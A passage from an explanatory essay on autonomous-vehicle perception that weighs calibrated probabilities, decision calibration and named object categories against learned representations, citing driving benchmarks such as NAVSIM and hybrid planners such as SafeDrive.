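The size of ε matters a great deal for rare, serious errors. If a miss has a loss of 1, a needless stop has a loss of 0.002 at the earlier ratio of 500 to 1. With ε at 0.01, a predictor that made the car brake for every object would satisfy the guarantee, because doing so incurs a loss of at most 0.002 per object. A useful ε might be 0.0002, a tenth of the loss from a needless stop.

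Recent work has reduced the data needed for such precision. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) shows that an omnipredictor needs hardly more data than a predictor trained for one loss. Its predictor is randomised, however, so the same image could receive two different probabilities, which makes faults harder to reproduce. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removes the randomness with essentially the same amount of data, which grows as 1/ε². The data needed for full multicalibration grows as 1/ε³. Ignoring constants and the complexity of C, an ε of 0.0002 corresponds to 25 million examples for omniprediction, which a large fleet could plausibly collect, and 125 billion for multicalibration, which it could not plausibly collect.

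Pool Adjacent Violators, a recalibration method from the 1950s, sorts examples by score, compares the observed frequencies, and merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher score goes with a lower frequency. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that the result is an omnipredictor relative to all adjustments that preserve the order of the scores. A company can therefore recalibrate a finished detector once, before anyone agrees on how bad each kind of error is. The method can't correct a wrong order, so a bag that scored higher than a child will never score lower afterwards.

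*Panprediction* (2025) extends omniprediction to losses measured within overlapping groups, and *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) extends it to more than two categories.

A predictor still can't estimate the probability of an outcome it never learned. If it was trained only to distinguish children from everything else, it works with any penalty for hitting a child but can't identify deep water. The theory also applies to predicted consequences, such as "would stall the engine", so it supports separating probabilities from penalties more than it supports using named categories. The advantage of named categories is that, unlike affordances, they don't depend on the vehicle.

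### Errors that could change a decision

With many categories, full calibration becomes impractical. It requires that, among all objects given the same list of probabilities, the categories occur in those proportions. With probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 possible lists for ten categories and about 20 million for 20.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, ask for less. Their condition, decision calibration, starts from a set of cost tables that planners might use and requires that

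average predicted cost of the chosen actions = average actual cost of those actions

This must hold for every table in the set, even if the planner chose the actions using a different table from the set. When it holds, a planner that minimises expected cost under its own table can't do better on average by acting on another table in the set. The company can also work out the average cost of its decisions before it knows the outcomes.

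If each table has at most K actions, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with K and the number of categories. The algorithm searches for a division of the predictions into K groups, one per action, that exposes the largest average errors. It then shifts the predictions in each group by that group's average error and repeats the search.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on images of skin lesions in seven categories. In an example where the choice was whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much higher than predicted, and recalibration almost closed the gap. Over 500 random loss functions with three actions, the gap also shrank within about five rounds. The decisions themselves improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a more accurate prediction of their losses. On ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 categories, the gap still shrank, but by less.

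Decision calibration checks averages, so it can miss dangerous errors within a group. Suppose a detector assigns a 0.1% probability of being a child to each object in a set, and a tenth of the objects are in fog. If 1% of the objects in fog are children and none of the others are, the detector is right on average. The car never brakes for these objects because 0.1% is below its braking threshold of 0.2%, but it should brake for those in fog. Multicalibration would detect this error if fog were one of its groups.

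Computation is another obstacle. In *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) point out that Zhao and colleagues limited the data needed but not the computing time. The three also show that even checking decision calibration probably takes impractically long with many categories, assuming that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard. Their alternative calibrates the total probability of any group of categories. A planner needs that total if it has to brake for several of them.

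Calibrating each category separately isn't enough for that. In this example, the three sets contain equal numbers of objects:

| | Stated: child, rock | Actual: child, rock |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 20%, 20% | 40%, 40% |
| Second set | 20%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Third set | 0%, 20% | 0%, 0% |

Of all objects given a 20% chance of being a child, 20% are children, and the same is true of rocks. But for objects in the first set, the planner estimates a 40% chance of a child or a rock when the true chance is 80%. The method by Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum would correct this in time polynomial in the number of categories, though the exponent grows as the permitted error shrinks.

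Categories also make expected losses easy to calculate, because the planner only has to multiply probabilities by losses. An average position can mislead the planner. If a pedestrian is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the lane, her average position is in the middle, and a planner that avoided only the middle could hit her. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend decision calibration to such cases in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*. Their efficient method assumes that the planner chooses actions at random, with better actions more likely. They prove that checking calibration can require far more data when the planner always takes the best action. A planner could use very little randomness, but few engineers would want any in an emergency stop.

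### Do labels help a machine learn to act?

Categories might also help a network learn to drive. Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) tested this in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* with three tasks in computer games: driving in a city, riding a dirt bike on a mountain trail and fighting opponents in a maze. Some networks received only the image. Others also received maps of object categories and outlines, distance, motion and, except in the maze task, surface colour.

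With perfect maps taken from the game, the success rate roughly doubled in the city and on the trail, and the number of opponents killed rose by more than 20%. Categories and distance helped most. Maps predicted by a small network also improved results significantly.

The maps mainly helped in unfamiliar places. On city streets used in training, a network without maps and one with perfect maps both succeeded 97% of the time. On new routes, the network without maps needed about ten times as much training data to match a network of the same design that had learned to predict them. The improvement came from names and geometry together, so the test doesn't show how much the names contributed. It also counted any damage to the car as a failure, whether the car had hit a wall or a pedestrian.

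Newer driving networks often use models pretrained on huge image collections, which could make perception labels redundant. Many researchers compare these networks on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded traffic from 0 to 100, based on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. *PRIX* (2025) reports that its planner scored only 70.4 when trained on planning alone, and that the score rose as the researchers added training on detecting objects, classifying them and labelling the image by category.

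In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. They trained a planner called TransFuser to imitate the internal representation of one of five large pretrained models, with and without perception labels. The table uses an extended NAVSIM score, and some entries are derived from the gains they report.

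| | No pretrained model | Worst of five | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| With perception labels | 83.6 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| Without | 82.6 | 86.4 | 89.1 |

The labels made almost no difference with the best pretrained model but raised the score by 2.4 points with the worst. Imitating a network with random weights lowered the score, so the improvement came from what the pretrained models had learned beforehand. A second planner, trained without perception labels, reached 92.3.

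*DriveZero* (2026) used no hand-labelled objects, lanes or distances for its perception model, yet it scored 94.8 on the original NAVSIM measure, the same as the human driver. This is strong evidence that a network can learn to drive well on this benchmark without hand-labelled categories.

DriveZero doesn't show that names are useless, because one of its pretrained models, SigLIP2, learned from images paired with text, which is full of nouns. *EponaV2* (2026) calls its model "perception-free" because it uses no manual labels, but the model still learns to predict maps of future categories and distances. According to *NTR* (2026), planning alone gives a network only a weak signal about which visual evidence to keep.

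Evidence from robot arms is also mixed. In *Mask World Model*, Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the future outlines of the arm and the objects it handles, instead of full video images. The system completed 98.3% of simulated tasks on the LIBERO benchmark and 67.5% of trials with a real arm, substantially more than systems that predicted images. But outlines discard detail that a gripper may need. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) found that the signals most useful for movement are often strongest in the middle of a vision network, well before its final description of the scene. *VisualThink-VLA* (2026) considered distance and category maps as extra inputs but left both out of its standard version.

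Labels seem most useful when a network has little data or weak pretraining. Average driving scores may also understate the value of labels in rare situations.

### Duties that depend on a name

A city bus and a school bus can have the same size, shape and speed, but US drivers have to wait only for the school bus while passengers get off. A network that learns from consequences is unlikely to discover this, because most drivers who illegally pass a school bus hit nobody. If one such pass in 100,000 injured a child (an invented figure), the risk would be about 1/200 of the 0.2% braking threshold, and a planner that considered only that risk would drive on. Lawmakers have already decided that drivers must wait, so the planner shouldn't recalculate the risk for each bus.

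Engineers could train the network to report "must not be passed" instead of "school bus". People would then have to apply the law when labelling the training images, so their instructions would still include the category. The labels would also be tied to one version of the law, which varies between US states. Many exempt drivers on the far side of a divided road, for example. If the network reports the school bus, its lights and the road layout separately, engineers can adapt the rule to each state without retraining the network.

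This is the strongest argument for names, but it only works if the system has the right ones, and researchers often choose categories for other purposes. ImageNet has a category for school buses and more than 100 for breeds of dog. The road maps that Zhang, Tian and colleagues used to train TransFuser have seven classes, only one of them for vehicles. The system never had a "school bus" label, so removing its labels can't show how useful one would be.

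A name also has no effect until someone connects it to an action. In Waymo's school bus recall, the cars began to yield to the bus, but then drove on because of another rule. The connection can also be wrong from the start. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) used category labels to teach networks to suppress irrelevant background. It classed roads, vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lights as relevant, and sky, buildings and vegetation as irrelevant. This raised the scores of all six driving systems tested by 0.3 to 1.0 points on a difficult version of NAVSIM. But a fallen tree across the road is also vegetation, and a network trained to suppress vegetation features might respond to it less.

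The same researchers got a larger improvement, 1.4 points on their main system, by teaching it to represent scenes with similar traffic in similar ways. That method marks detected objects by whether they lie along the car's path and does not use their category names.

A classifier whose probabilities must add up to 100% has to divide them among the categories it knows, even when an object fits none of them. It might rate a mattress on the motorway as 50% "car" and 50% "road sign". Omniprediction and decision calibration don't protect against this if such objects were missing from the data.

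### What people can check

Named outputs help people find faults. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second because Uber's system had recorded a label and a predicted path for the woman. A list of several hundred learned numbers would have been much harder to interpret.

Named categories also let a car send a remote worker a question that the worker can answer quickly. This adds a new way to fail, because the worker can answer wrongly, as happened in Austin.

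A readable label isn't necessarily the reason for an action. If a planner also receives a learned representation, it may respond to something there that has no name, even though every object on the engineer's screen looks correct. Labels used only in training provide even less to check. The method in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* discards its category and object detectors before the car drives. Training with these detectors may improve the network's driving, but the network doesn't output any categories that a person could inspect.

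The argument that named categories make a system easier to inspect rests mostly on investigations like the one in Tempe, which show that labels can help people explain a crash afterwards. A controlled test would ask engineers to diagnose the same faults with and without named outputs, and measure how many faults they found and how often they blamed the wrong part.

### Training for categories, geometry and driving together

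Hybrid systems try to keep the advantages of explicit objects while letting the driving task shape what the network learns. One example is SparseDrive, whose plans collided less often when training gave more weight to the near edges of objects. Another is *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026), whose training loss includes separate terms for detecting and classifying objects, predicting their motion, mapping the road, imitating expert drivers and judging the safety of a path.

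SafeDrive first detects objects with cameras and lidar. It then narrows 256 standard paths down to 128 candidates and predicts how other road users would move if the car took each one. For every road user i and future step h, it estimates the probability p of no collision, and it multiplies these probabilities together:

no-collision score = product over all i and h of p(i, h)

A similar calculation checks whether the car would stay on the road. The system combines both results with scores for comfort, progress and similarity to human driving, then chooses the best path. An engineer can see which road user made a path look dangerous, and when.

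On NAVSIM, SafeDrive scored 91.6, with collisions in 61 of 12,146 scenes. In closed-loop simulation on Bench2Drive, a set of difficult routes, its success rate was only 42.4%, though this was the best of the systems compared.

Kim and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. The score was 90.9 without the detailed collision and road checks, 91.5 with only the collision check, 91.4 with only the road check, and 91.6 with both, so the benefits of the two checks largely overlap. These comparisons show the value of checking individual objects and moments, but they all kept the category labels, so they don't measure how much the names contribute.

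Removing parts of other hybrids has given less consistent results. *MAP* (2025) reports that taking certain modules out of a larger system hardly changed its performance. But MAP itself had a relatively poor collision rate, perhaps because it has no modules for tracking, motion prediction or occupancy. In *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026), removing either of two training components improved several scores for mapping and motion prediction but made the planned paths less accurate and less safe. Choosing a version by perception scores alone might therefore have favored the one that planned worse.

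Geometry can also train a planner directly. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) aligns planned paths with the centre of the lane and penalises paths that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. Neither step requires identifying the type of vehicle in the way.

SafeDrive discards objects with a low classification score before it checks for collisions, a step where relying on geometry would be safer. A discarded object has no effect on a path's score, as if the car were certain not to hit it. If the probability of no collision with a mattress is 90% at each of eight future steps, including the mattress would multiply the path's score by 0.43. Engineers could avoid this problem by checking for collisions with every object the sensors clearly detect, whatever its classification score, and using the category only for decisions that depend on it, such as whether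 to wait for a bus.
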